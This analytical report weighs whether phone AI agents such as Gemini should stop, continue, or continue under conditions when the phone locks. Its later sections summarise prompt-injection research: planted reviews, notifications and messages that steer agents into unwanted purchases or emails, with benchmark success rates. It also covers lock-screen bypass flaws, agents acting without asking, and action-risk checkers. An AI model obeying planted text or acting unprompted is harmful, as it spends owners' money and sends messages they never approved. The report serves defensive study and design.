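With screen automation, Google intends the owner to finalise a transaction personally, while Spark can make a purchase after the owner approves it. This difference is a design choice, since running on a phone or a server doesn't require it. An owner who has to make the last tap will probably see the app's own checkout page, with the price and the pickup point. An owner who approves a request from Spark may see only Spark's description of the purchase, unless they open the remote browser.

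Google also chose to make the notification chip permanent, and to let owners send texts but not read their calendar from a locked phone. Whether Gemini stops or continues a running task when the phone locks is also Google's choice, because Android supports both.

Some of these choices apply to only one of the ways an agent works, which can mislead an owner. Google says connected apps still work when screen automation is off. So if an owner sets screen automation to "Do not allow" to stop Gemini from ordering cars, but has connected their Lyft account, Gemini can still deal with Lyft directly.

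## The case for letting the agent continue

People hand a task to an agent so that they can stop thinking about it. If the owner has to keep the phone awake and watch, they spend longer watching than they would have spent doing the task themselves. On this view, locking the phone is meant to keep strangers out, and an owner who asks for a ride to the airport and then locks the phone still wants the ride.

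Google comes closest to arguing for letting the agent continue. In *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, Brooks (2026), a vice president at Google, writes that Gemini "handles the logistics while you stay in the moment". *Richard* (2026), a research paper on a voice-first assistant for mobile devices, argues for "separating user participation from task execution time" so that people can turn their attention away from the device. In Jin and colleagues' desktop prototype, the agent similarly keeps working when the user collapses its window.

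Brooks and Google's February announcement of screen automation both promoted background work, but neither mentioned locked phones. Letting that work continue after the phone locks is a further step, and the unreleased code text from July suggests that Google was preparing to take it. Google's data-centre agent, which is free in six countries according to *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026), already works while the phone is locked. If phone agents had to stop when the phone locked, owners could give some of the same errands to a data-centre agent instead.

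### How long agents take

Johnson (2026) spent five days testing Gemini on a Pixel 10 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra for *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*. Gemini took about nine minutes to order a chicken teriyaki dinner from Uber Eats. It made a couple of mistakes and struggled to find a side of greens that was in plain view on the menu, but it recovered without help. After Johnson confirmed a departure time, it took about three minutes to reserve an Uber to the airport for the next day. She judged Gemini much slower than almost anyone using their own phone.

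Other reviewers agreed about the speed. 9to5Google's *Gemini can now order your lunch as Android app control rolls out* describes ordering a chicken sandwich and concludes that the agent isn't really faster than filling the cart by hand. In Financial Express' *Living with Google Pixel 11 Pro’s ‘ambient AI’ for 30 days*, the reviewer complains of waiting 15 seconds for the agent to process the screen, which is a long time for someone rushing to catch a flight.

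PMTalk's *Is Doubao’s AI Phone the Future iPhone?* survives as a condensed repost and is weaker evidence, but it reports that ByteDance's Doubao took six minutes to order a coffee, longer than ordering by hand. Honor's YOYO assistant completed a similar order in one minute. If other agents become that fast, watching them will take much less time, and saving the owner's attention will be a weaker reason to let them run unattended on short errands.

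Laboratory figures are in the same range. *MobileExplorer* (2026) tests an agent whose model runs on the phone. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 tasks in Android apps, the agent averaged 185.82 seconds and 9.24 steps per task, or about 20 seconds a step. It completed 59 of the tasks.

None of these tests gives a time for a person doing the same job, so any comparison has to assume one.

### How much attention the owner saves

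Take Johnson's nine-minute dinner. Suppose the order would take two minutes by hand, and that giving the command and reviewing the basket at the end takes half a minute. The owner's saving S, in minutes, is

$$S = h - s - w$$

where h is the time the order takes by hand, s is the time spent on the command and the final review, and w is the time spent watching in between. If each check takes 15 seconds, the results are as follows.

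| What the owner does | Time watching (w) | Total attention (s + w) | Saving (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches throughout | 9 min | 9.5 min | −7.5 min |
| Checks twice | 0.5 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Doesn't watch | 0 min | 0.5 min | 1.5 min |

An owner who watches the agent order dinner from start to finish spends nearly five times as long as one who orders it by hand. T3's *Gemini creeping towards total control of your phone* questioned why anyone would automate a few taps if they had to be ready to intervene.

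Two 15-second checks preserve two-thirds of the saving, so the calculation is a strong argument against constant watching but only a weak one against occasional checks. A check may well take longer than 15 seconds, though, because the owner has to pick up the phone, unlock it, open the live view, understand what the agent has done and return to what they were doing. At 45 seconds each, two checks would use up the whole saving. El Dia's *La era del celular autónomo*, a report on tests of the Pixel 11, reached the similar conclusion that the promised saving turns into stress when the owner must constantly check for errors.

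Better design can make it easier to check on an agent. *Sidekick* (2026) describes a prototype that signals a computer agent's state through ambient cues and summarises its completed actions when the user returns. In a study with 30 participants, people multitasked better with it than with text updates. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes Sidecar, a panel that offers the user decisions and suggestions to explore while the agent works. That might make the wait more useful, but only for someone who stays at the screen.

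The calculation also holds only if the agent succeeds. If it fails and the owner has to place the whole order by hand, they lose another two minutes. At *MobileExplorer*'s failure rate of 49%, an owner who never watches would save about half a minute per order on average, and one who checks twice would save almost nothing. Gemini probably fails less often on the apps it supports, since Johnson saw only a couple of failures in five days, but she doesn't give a rate.

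Johnson's failures tended to come in the first minute or two, when an app needed permission to use her location or still had a delivery address in Nevada. An owner could catch these problems by checking the screen once early on, and then put the phone away. Other mistakes show up in the finished basket. Le Goff says in *Pixel 10 : Gemini prépare les courses à l’écran* that when Singh wanted a coffee he had ordered before, Gemini added everything else from the old order too. The owner can correct that at checkout without having watched Gemini fill the basket.

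Watching the agent is also less useful if the owner can do little about what they see. Le Goff reports that, according to Google's help page, Pixel 10 owners can stop a task but can't take control of it on the screen, although Singh describes being able to do both. In one of 9to5Google's tests, the live view filled the screen until the reviewer forced the phone to reboot.

The saving depends on the agent working while the phone is locked only if the owner stops using the phone. An owner who spends the nine minutes reading the news on it keeps it unlocked, so a rule that stopped the agent at the lock wouldn't affect them. An owner who wants to do something else, such as check yet again that a passport is in the bag (Johnson's example), would have to keep waking the phone or come back to an unfinished order.

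### Tasks that mostly involve waiting

Watching an agent work makes less sense the longer its task takes. An owner might ask an agent to book a flight if the fare drops, reply when a restaurant answers, or take a grocery delivery slot when one opens. Such a task may need two minutes of tapping spread over six hours.

An agent doesn't need to work on a locked phone just to wait for something, though. A restaurant's reply arrives as a message, and many travel apps can alert the owner to a lower fare. The agent could pause when the phone locks and resume when the owner next unlocks it, which would usually only delay the task.

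A delay until the owner returns matters when the opportunity might disappear. Brooks gives the example of Gemini securing a front-row bike in a spin class. If a place opens at three in the morning and is taken within ten minutes, an agent that waits for its owner to wake up will miss it. But Google says Gemini leaves the final confirmation to the owner, so even an agent that worked through the night might stop at the confirmation step. To secure the bike, it would need permission to complete the booking as well as to keep working while the phone is locked. Permission to book would be easier to justify for a class with free cancellation than for a non-refundable flight.

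Tasks that start at a set hour raise the same difficulty. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* suggests scheduling daily briefings, but repeats Google's advice not to schedule sensitive tasks. A briefing can go wrong without costing the owner money. The advice therefore supports unattended scheduled work mainly where little is at stake, which probably excludes arranging a 5 a.m. ride to the airport.

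### Phones that lock themselves

Phones lock themselves after a short period without a touch, often as little as 30 seconds, unless the owner has chosen a longer timeout. Stopping agents at every lock would therefore interrupt many tasks that nobody had decided to stop. With a 30-second timeout, an owner who asked for Johnson's airport ride and put the phone down would come back to find most of the work not done.

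The timeout could stop the agent even while the owner is supervising it. Someone watching the live view has no reason to touch the screen while things are going well, so the phone might lock. The assistant's maker could prevent this by keeping the screen on, as video apps do.

This is a good objection to treating the lock as an instruction. It is a weaker objection to treating the lock as a sign that nobody is watching, because a phone that locked itself after going untouched may well have been left alone. The owner hasn't cancelled the ride, but they may not notice if the agent picks the wrong terminal.

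Pressing the power button isn't a clear instruction to stop the agent, because people also press it out of habit or to prevent accidental taps in a pocket. A compromise that stopped the agent only after a button press, and let it continue when the screen locked automatically, would also treat two locked phones differently even though neither owner could see what the agent was doing.

### The comparison with ordinary background work

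Locked phones already fetch email, back up photos and download updates, and few owners would want them to stop. Much of this work uses the owner's accounts and private data with nobody watching. Supporters of unattended agents can fairly point out that the lock controls who can use the phone and has never required all activity to stop.

But a download is a fixed operation. The file and its source are specified in advance, and the phone can check that the whole file has arrived and try again if the download fails. An agent has to choose its actions, and there is often no equivalent check on the result. When Johnson asked for a chicken combo plate, the menu offered half portions, and Gemini correctly selected two. The app would also have accepted an order for one. Google warns that Gemini may add the wrong quantity or forget an item.

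Some tasks that seem as fixed as a download still require the agent to interpret the request. Singh's result shows that Gemini had to do this even for "Repeat my coffee order." Brooks suggests photographing a travel brochure and asking Gemini to find a similar tour for six people, which leaves the agent to decide what counts as similar.

Scheduled emails and spam filters are better comparisons. An email scheduled for midnight can go out while the owner's phone is locked, and it can't be undone once the recipient has read it. People accept this because they wrote every word beforehand. A spam filter sorts messages without the owner's review and sometimes hides a genuine one, which people accept because they can recover it.

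Like a spam filter, an agent that fills a basket makes choices that the owner can reverse, in this case before paying. Checking a fare is safer still. An agent that pays for an order or writes and sends a message also makes the choice itself, but the owner can't easily undo the result. The comparison with background work therefore supports letting an agent prepare an order on a locked phone, but gives little support to letting it pay.

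### Owners who find touchscreens hard to use

Delegation may help most when using the phone takes the most effort. Suppose an owner with a hand tremor needs ten minutes to order the same dinner. With the other assumptions unchanged, they would save half a minute by watching the agent throughout, nine minutes by checking twice, and nine and a half by not watching. This owner may also find it difficult to unlock the phone, which would make each interruption at the lock more of a burden for them than for other people.

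A lit screen is also a poor test of whether a blind owner is supervising the agent. Someone who uses a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen aloud, may leave the display dark for privacy and could still follow the agent through spoken updates.

These benefits depend on the rest of the product. In the tests El Dia describes, the tester had to hold down a button to dictate a long grocery order, and the phone switched off because holding that button for a minute restarts it. Google said owners don't need to keep holding the button, but the assistant stopped listening when the tester let go early. Having to hold the button would be a serious obstacle for someone with a weak grip. A person who struggles with small buttons still has to get through the checkout.

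Mistakes also take up more of these owners' time. If the agent fails, the owner with a tremor has to spend ten minutes placing the order by hand. Even at *MobileExplorer*'s failure rate, letting the agent work unwatched would save them more than four and a half minutes per order on average. None of the reviewers reports timing a disabled owner, so the size of the benefit is a guess, but it could be large enough to matter in deciding what the agent should do when the screen locks.

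## The case for stopping when the phone locks

Locking is the clearest sign a phone has that its owner is no longer present. People who would stop the agent at that point argue that it shouldn't keep spending money or sending messages for someone who can't see what it's doing.

Google's advice supports the case for stopping when the phone locks. Google tells people who use screen automation that "monitoring your tasks is the most important way to protect against risk", and asks them to watch especially closely when a mistake could be a problem. An agent that keeps working on a locked phone does so without that monitoring.

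The argument also relies on what people expect. An owner who locks a phone and puts it away probably assumes that it will do nothing consequential in their name until they pick it up again. Phone makers have encouraged this assumption. The Android Open Source Project tells manufacturers that it should be obvious to users when a device is locked. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) warns that losing a phone often leads to fraud, and describes a way to lock a lost phone so that a thief who knows the PIN still can't open it. An owner who had just done that would be dismayed to learn that an agent on the phone was still ordering groceries. However, these sources show how companies present the lock, not what owners expect when they lock their phones routinely. Some owners already schedule messages to go out while the phone is locked.

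A firm rule would also give owners a simple way to stop an agent running on the phone. If locking always halted it, anyone who felt uneasy could stop it by pressing the power button, without having to find the right notification or menu.

The lock is often a late sign that the owner has left. On a phone set to lock after ten minutes without a touch, Johnson's nine-minute dinner order would finish before the phone locked, even if the owner had left the room at the start. On a phone that stays unlocked in a trusted place, the rule might never stop the agent. The rule would work best for long absences away from home, when the phone is most likely to be locked and the owner least able to step in.

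### Someone else holding the phone

A stranger who picks up the locked phone can't get into its apps or, because of Android's locked-device check, start a new Computer Control session. They can still give the assistant any lock-screen commands the owner allows.

Flaws in Gemini have let someone holding a locked phone do more than the owner allowed. In July, *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* (Cluley, 2026) reported that an unusual touch gesture could bypass Gemini's PIN request on an Android 16 phone. The person holding the phone could then send text and WhatsApp messages as the owner, even if the owner had withdrawn Gemini's access to those apps. They could also reconnect apps to Gemini, and the apps stayed connected after the owner unlocked the phone. A Google spokesperson said in *Android Bug Allowed Gemini To Let Anyone Send Messages* (ETV Bharat,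 2026) that a fix was "scheduled for a full deployment this week" and that the bug wasn't specific to Google's Pixel phones.

Another flaw involved Deep Research, a Gemini feature that compiles reports. According to Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026), the researcher who found it said that someone with brief access to a locked phone could switch Google accounts, change security settings and copy the owner's conversations with Gemini. They could also turn on calling and messaging from the lock screen for later use. Google said it had patched the flaw in 2024, but the researcher says the patch fixed only part of it. Cluley reports that a researcher reproduced the flaw in May 2026 on a fully updated Pixel 6a.

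Two further reports describe timing errors. The security researcher ndevtk (2025) found that a newly opened app could briefly appear over the lock screen, where a person could interact with it, and that Gemini was one of several ways to open an app like this. Google apparently wouldn't confirm whether its fix covered all of them. Payatu's *Android Lock Screen Bypass Through Google Gemini* describes a bypass that exposed Google accounts, Gemini data and connected apps. The researcher disclosed the bypass to Google.

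Such leaks can also happen on iPhones and through features other than voice assistants. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* (2026) lists a flaw in the iPhone's accessibility features that could reveal sensitive information on a locked device. Apple addressed an earlier exposure by "restricting options offered on a locked device", according to a listing by the security company Intruder. Supporters of stopping propose the same remedy for agents.

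Stopping a running task when the phone locks would not have prevented any of these flaws, because they involved new commands or leaked information, not a task the owner had already started. But the flaws do support stopping indirectly. Cluley argues that every new ability Gemini gains at the lock screen gives attackers another possible way in. If Gemini could also operate apps there, a similar flaw might let a stranger order goods as well as send texts.

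Supporters of letting the agent continue can reply that a virtual display shows nothing to the person holding the phone, and that a session reaches only the apps the owner approved. This reply works well if a stranger can only look at the phone, but is less convincing if they can also give instructions. Suppose the agent is halfway through booking the airport ride and the assistant accepts spoken corrections from the lock screen. The stranger could change the pickup point, and the list of approved apps wouldn't prevent it, because the ride app is on the list.

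A stranger might also approve a task that the agent has prepared. If the owner could confirm the ride from a notification without unlocking the phone, so could anyone else. Stopping the agent when the phone locks reduces this danger, but doesn't remove it if the booking was already waiting for confirmation. The assistant's maker could address it more directly by requiring a PIN or fingerprint for every correction and approval, while letting the agent continue with the original request.

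### Planted instructions that nobody sees arrive

A message containing a prompt injection has no effect until an agent reads it. If the message arrives overnight, an agent that stops when the phone locks won't read it then, but it might well read it in the morning, when the owner unlocks the phone and the agent resumes. The delay helps only if the owner notices the message first or is watching when the agent reads it.

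Researchers have repeatedly shown that planted instructions work on phone agents. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GhostEI-Bench*, ran agents on simulated Android phones. In 75 of their 110 cases, a deceptive pop-up or text message appeared while the agent was working, sometimes just as it was about to enter sensitive data. Another 11 cases tested whether the agent mishandled private information already on the phone, and in the remaining 24 the user's own request was harmful, so the overall results don't measure injection alone. The researchers calculated a vulnerability rate:

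$$V = \frac{F + P}{N - B}$$

F is the number of cases in which the agent fully followed the attack, and P is the number in which it partly did. N is the total number of cases, and B is the number in which the agent failed because of its own limitations without being deceived. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the most resistant model, the formula gives (6 + 6) / (110 − 37), or 16.4%.

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put an attacker's instructions inside content that agents ordinarily read, such as emails, web pages, social media posts and calendar entries. The user's request was always harmless. After each run, the researchers checked the state of the simulated phone, for example to see whether the agent had emailed the attacker's address. They excluded runs in which the agent never reached the planted text.

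In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added text to still screenshots in places where an app displays other people's writing, such as product reviews. In one example, a user wants reviews of battery life, and a planted review leads the agent to add the product to the cart. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent's next action was the one the attacker wanted.

| Experiment | Models tested | Cases | Attack success rate |
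|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, *GhostEI-Bench* | Nine, in eleven set-ups | 110, across 14 apps | 16.4% (GPT-5) to 56.3% (UI-TARS-7B-SFT) |
| Guo and colleagues, *MIRAGE* | Five | 1,111 screenshots from ten apps | 23.0% (Qwen3-VL-32B) to 30.2% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Chen and colleagues, *MobileWorldSafety* | Six | 142, across 13 apps | 40.4% (MAI-UI-8B) to 66.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because *MIRAGE* tests a single action and the other two test whole tasks. They also don't measure how often Google's Gemini would fail on an owner's phone, because the researchers used their own agent set-ups, without the confirmations and app restrictions that Google builds around screen automation. Newer models may do better, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o, but greater ability isn't a reliable defence. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the six models in *MobileWorldSafety*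 at reaching the planted text, and also the most likely to follow it.

*MobileWorldSafety* found that telling two models to treat content on the phone as untrusted lowered the attacks' success rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for the first and from 57.9% to 41.5% for the second. But the number of tasks in which the agent resisted the attack and then failed to finish the job rose from 2 to 20 for the first and from 5 to 19 for the second. An owner who left such an agent working overnight would be safer, but more likely to find the task unfinished in the morning.

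Notifications are an obvious danger on a locked phone because they keep arriving while the owner is away. *Not an A11y* (2026) tested an Android agent called MobileRun with the model Gemma 4 31B and found that attacks using planted notifications succeeded 80% of the time. Several kinds of text planted inside apps succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. An agent that reads only a virtual display might never read a notification on the physical screen, but it would still read the reviews and messages inside the app it was operating.

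*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tests understate the risk. Researchers may plant an instruction on a page the agent never visits, then record the agent as safe. *MobileProbe* observes the agent's route before choosing where to plant the instruction. Across 83 attacks in 12 apps, this method succeeded more often than human-written attacks against three types of agent.

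The same collection helps show how well a list of approved apps would protect the owner. Of its 83 attacks, 36 take place within a single app, where such a list wouldn't help. The other 47 involve more than one app, and the list would block them only if they required an app the owner hadn't approved. If the owner had approved a shopping app and a messaging app for the same session, for example, the list wouldn't stop an attack that used only those two.

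None of these four benchmarks varied whether the owner was present. They test an agent under attack with no owner who could step in, so their results apply to unattended agents whether or not the phone is locked. They are good evidence that leaving an agent alone with text written by other people is risky, but they can't show that the risk rises when the phone locks, or how much a watching owner would reduce it.

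An agent that works for longer also reads more. If each planted instruction it meets has a probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At GPT-5's rate of 16.4%, three encounters with planted text give about a 42% chance that at least one attack succeeds. This is only an illustration, because real attempts wouldn't be independent. Stopping when the phone locks doesn't change the success rate per encounter, and it reduces the number of encounters only if the planted text has gone by the time the agent resumes.

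An injection can also succeed while the owner is using the phone. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how messages from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack could manipulate Gemini through their notifications. According to Paganini's *Fake Context Alignment* (2026), the attack took effect when the owner asked Gemini to read the notifications, so the owner was listening. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) explains that the owner heard something different from what Gemini's security check processed, and that the check then authorised actions the owner had never knowingly approved.

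The possible results include a fake message from the owner's boss, an unwanted Zoom call and false information in Gemini's long-term memory (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker who altered that memory while the owner was using the phone might influence a task that ran days later, whether or not the agent stops when the phone locks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google improved the server software that screens incoming content. TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* dates the fix to the previous November. There is no evidence that anyone used the technique outside research.

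Locking the phone weakens defences that need someone to respond. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), a study of attacks on Gemini through calendar invitations, recommends that assistants show a countdown with a cancel button before certain operations. If the phone were locked and in another room, the owner would not see the countdown and the operation would go ahead. An agent that proceeds unless the owner cancels should therefore stop when the phone locks, even if an agent that waits for an explicit answer can continue.

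### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Ordinary mistakes are probably much more common than attacks. Every case in *GhostEI-Bench* contained a threat, yet GPT-5 failed through its own limitations in 37 cases and followed the attack in only 12. Across all eleven set-ups, agents failed for the same reason in 18% to 42% of cases. These figures include agents that got stuck, so they overstate how often an agent would do something its owner regrets.

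Stopping when the phone locks can keep one mistake from leading to others. Suppose the agent chooses the wrong terminal at 8:00 and the phone locks at 8:01. If the agent stops, the owner has only that error to correct. If it continues, it might message the driver about the wrong terminal or change a saved address to match. Gemini's confirmation requests are meant to catch both actions, so stopping adds less protection when they work. It adds more for an agent that can pay or send messages without asking.

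Stopping when the phone locks doesn't correct anything that has already gone wrong, and it can create a new problem if it interrupts a task partway. An owner might ask the agent to move a restaurant reservation from seven to eight. If the phone locks after the agent cancels the old reservation but before it books the new one, the owner has no table. The agent could book the new reservation first, or finish both steps before stopping, but its maker would have to anticipate which steps belong together.

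An owner who unlocks the phone isn't necessarily watching the agent. Someone who unlocks it to show a boarding pass isn't looking at the grocery order, but an agent that resumed automatically would continue with it. To make sure someone was watching, the agent would have to show the owner what it had done and wait for permission to go on. If the phone locked every 30 seconds, a nine-minute dinner order could require 17 of these interruptions.

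## The case for continuing under conditions

Under the middle view, whether an agent may keep working on a locked phone depends on its next action. It may compare prices and fill a basket within limits the owner has set, but it must wait for the owner to return before paying or sending messages. Supporters claim that this keeps most of the benefit of unattended work with little risk.

### Limits on the whole task

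Some conditions apply to the whole task, so nobody has to judge individual taps. One is that a task may start only while the phone is unlocked, much as Android already requires for new sessions. Someone with access to the phone was then probably there at the start, but the agent could still do things that person didn't ask for. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test that includes agents offering help unprompted, describes one that wrongly inferred that the user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and went to the account page without asking. The start rule wouldn't have stopped it if a session covering that app had already been open.

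A fixed list of apps can't prevent a mistake inside an approved app, such as a wrong delivery address in the grocery app. Google says it also designed Gemini to take only actions relevant to the task, but entering an address is relevant to ordering groceries.

A time limit stops a stuck agent from running all night. In *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an agent that combines taps with typed commands and other tools averaged 155 seconds a task, so a 15-minute limit would leave enough time for most errands. The limit would do little to prevent a bad purchase, which takes one tap. It could also interrupt a task halfway, as could stopping the agent when the screen locks.

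A spending limit caps what bad purchases can cost, but it should apply to the whole task rather than to each order. A limit of $60 per order would allow two orders of $55 if the agent repeated a purchase by mistake. Delivery fees and substitutions can also push the final charge above the total shown at checkout. A limit on the payment card would be more reliable than one the agent enforces, because the card issuer would still decline the charge if the agent misread the screen. Neither kind of limit would prevent mistakes that don't involve spending, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

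### Waiting for the owner to unlock

A more selective condition lets the agent read and prepare freely but requires the owner to unlock the phone before any irreversible action. Gemini's existing confirmations work similarly, though Google doesn't tie them to the lock.

Work the agent has prepared can go out of date. A price or delivery slot available at 11 p.m. may be gone by 7 a.m. The agent can check again when the owner unlocks the phone and point out what has changed, but it can't recover a slot that someone else has taken.

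The owner may also approve a request without knowing what it covers. Someone who unlocks the phone to read a message and sees a request to confirm a $54 order has little reason to suspect that the address is wrong. The request needs to show the shop, the total, the address, the delivery time and any substitutions, and the owner still has to read it.

In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, and 39 of them preferred an agent that also paused for confirmation partway to one that asked them to confirm only the finished result. The pauses came at points chosen to minimise the expected time spent on checking, correcting and redoing work, and they cut completion time by 13.54%. A pause can catch an early mistake before it spoils the steps that follow. An agent that prepares an order overnight can't use such pauses because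 its owner is asleep, but it could ask its most important question, such as where to deliver, before the owner puts the phone away.

Many harmful actions are also reversible, so a rule to wait before irreversible ones would miss them. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments from real phone use at which an agent's next action could cause harm, and graded 48.6% of them as "reversible but costly". An agent that stopped only for irreversible actions would handle nearly half of these moments without its owner. Reading is also risky, since planted text can mislead an agent that is only comparing prices.

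### Approval from a watch or another device

If owners could approve the agent's actions from a watch, they would not have to return to the phone. A stranger holding the locked phone could not give that approval, provided the watch locked itself when the owner took it off.

The drawback of a watch is its small screen. "Groceries, $54" fits, but a list of 40 items and an address hardly fit, and someone at dinner may tap "Approve" just to stop the buzzing. The watch could show only the most important detail, such as the address for a delivery or the recipient for a message. It could also let the owner refuse or postpone an action but require the phone for approval, much as Apple's strictest policy for app actions would. A tablet or laptop has room for the whole order. A sleeping owner can't respond on any of these devices unless it wakes them.

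### How well software sorts actions by risk

Conditions that depend on the action work only if software can recognise risky actions. The software can miss a dangerous action or interrupt a harmless one. Google warns that Gemini may make unauthorised purchases, and that it may also hand over steps it could normally do itself.

In some designs the agent decides when to ask the owner. For *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation*, Kahlon, Galgani and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark where an assistant should consult the owner in 772 recorded phone tasks. They then tested Gemini 1.5. The version given screenshots, a text description of the screen and worked examples missed 38% of the needed questions, and 84% of the questions it asked were needless. It asked nearly one needless question per task. A simpler version missed only 16% of the needed questions, but 92% of the questions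 it asked were needless.

These are old models, and most of the questions concerned missing details, such as which London station to leave from. In a sample, only 7% were requests for the owner to confirm a step. People don't fully agree on when to ask, either. The two annotators reached a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Training can make an agent better at asking its owner for input when it needs to. In *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 975 screenshots that called for the owner's involvement, including logins, payments and file deletions. It asked correctly in 52.6% of cases, against 5.8% for the best model they compared it with. They wrote every test instruction to require a question, so the result gives little evidence of how often the model asks needless ones.

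*VeriOS* (2025) makes the decision more rigid. Its agent first classifies the situation as normal or untrustworthy, and must act if it is normal and ask the owner if it isn't. Once the owner has answered, the agent must act without asking again about that step. This prevents endless questions, but if the agent misclassifies a payment page as normal, it must act without asking.

Newer models do better at risky moments. In cases where Tang and colleagues expected an agent to ask for confirmation, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action 8.8% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3.2% of the time. AutoGLM 9B, a small model, never did, but this reflects inability rather than caution, since it did nothing relevant in 63% of these cases. Choosing an agent by harm rate alone would therefore favor the one least able to do the job.

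The other approach is to have a separate program check each action before the phone carries it out. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, let the owner set a risk budget, α. Their checker gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 1. The agent goes ahead if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. Otherwise a second model decides whether to ask the owner, have the agent reconsider, or abandon the action. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

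$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

Here n is the number of past actions that people or software have labelled as harmful or harmless. L_i(τ) is 1 if action i was harmful and the threshold would have let it through, and 0 otherwise. The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the next action is harmful. With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones.

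The guarantee holds only on average, and only if new actions resemble the labelled ones. It also applies to single actions rather than whole orders. With a 1% limit on harmful actions, orders of 23 steps, the average task length for the *PhoneHarness* agent, could still average 0.23 harmful actions each, or about one for every four orders. The formula also gives the wrong brand of yoghurt and the wrong address equal weight if the labels count both as harmful.

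On 150 tasks designed to be risky, Feng and colleagues measured a harm rate of 4.37% with their checker. The AutoGLM agent had a slightly lower rate without it, 3.58%, but handled far fewer tasks correctly (44.4% against 79.8%). Hand-written rules did much worse, with a harm rate of 24.37% and an over-intervention rate of 46.15%. Those results come from one set of rules for 29 apps, and a rule written for the payment button of a single grocery app might do better.

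In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) separate actions that prepare something, such as filling in a transfer, from actions that commit the owner to it, such as confirming the transfer. Their checker must block any action that commits the owner to something they didn't authorise. It may step in earlier, once the agent does something that the owner's request doesn't explain. The screen doesn't always show whether a button such as "Send" will complete a transfer or only open a confirmation page, so the researchers don't penalise the checker for calling a tap on such a button unsafe.

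Checkers were tested on 210 recorded tasks with unauthorised actions, each paired with a harmless task in which the owner had authorised the same operations. The table shows the results beside the earlier ones, but the rates measure different things and can't be ranked directly.

| Research | What decides | Dangerous actions or needed questions missed | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahlon and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 | The agent | 38% of needed questions | 84% of questions asked |
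| Ai and colleagues | The agent | 47.4% of needed questions, missed or wrong | Every test needed a question |
| Tang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | The agent | Unsafe action in 8.8% of cases needing confirmation | Every test was risky |
| Feng and colleagues, on the public MobileRisk test | A separate checker | 23.5% of risky cases | 53.9% of safe cases |
| Zhang and colleagues, small model for phones | A separate checker | 20.3% of violations | 15.7% of harmless tasks |
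| Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash | A separate checker | 3.4% of violations | 7.6% of harmless tasks |

Of the last two, Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more accurate, but it runs on a server, so the phone has to send it every screen. A compressed version of the small model took a median of 4.7 seconds per check on a phone processor. That would add nearly two minutes to a 23-step order, which hardly matters if the agent is working overnight.

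An action's risk often depends on what the owner has authorised. Zhang and colleagues tested a checker on 35 pairs of identical actions, with one action in each pair authorised and the other not. It judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs when it kept a running record of the owner's permissions, but in only seven without the record. Tang and colleagues found something similar when they judged the same answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro by two rules. They rated 7.5% of the answers unsafe under a rule that favoured asking, and 34% under one that let the agent act whenever the instruction gave it enough authority, presumably because many of its questions now counted as wrong. A fixed list of dangerous buttons can't settle such cases, since tapping "Send" is right if the owner asked to send a message and wrong if they asked only for a draft.

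### One grocery order under four rules

Suppose the owner asks the agent at 11:00 p.m. to order the usual groceries for home delivery between eight and ten the next morning. The order comes to $54, and the shop accepts orders for that slot until midnight. The phone locks at 11:01, and the owner next unlocks it at 7:00 a.m. The app also has their mother's address saved, which is plausible because Google suggests "Order groceries to my mom's house" as a request.

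| Rule | What the owner finds if all goes well | What they find if the agent picks the mother's address |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the lock | A few items in the basket and no morning slot | The same, if the agent hadn't reached the address page |
| Continue freely | A $54 order, due between eight and ten | A $54 order, due at their mother's house |
| Prepare the basket and wait | A full basket, nothing paid and no morning slot | The same, with the wrong address at checkout |
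| Buy within a limit of $60 | A $54 order, due between eight and ten | A $54 order, due at their mother's house |

The spending limit would not stop the order from going to the wrong address, because the total would still be within the limit. The limit would help if the agent tripled every quantity by mistake, because the agent would then hold the $162 order, whereas an agent that continued freely would pay for it.

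If the agent prepares the basket and waits, the owner can correct the address before paying. But an owner who taps "Confirm" without checking the address still sends the food to their mother, and later in the day. If the agent has already paid, the owner has an hour to change the address, provided the shop allows it.

A better condition for this order would include the address as well as the amount. The agent could buy if the total was under $60 and the delivery was to the owner's home, and otherwise wait. The owner would get the morning slot if all went well, and would find an unpaid basket if the agent chose the wrong address. This works because the owner can state in advance what a correct order looks like, which would be much harder for a birthday present.

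### Most of the benefit at little risk?

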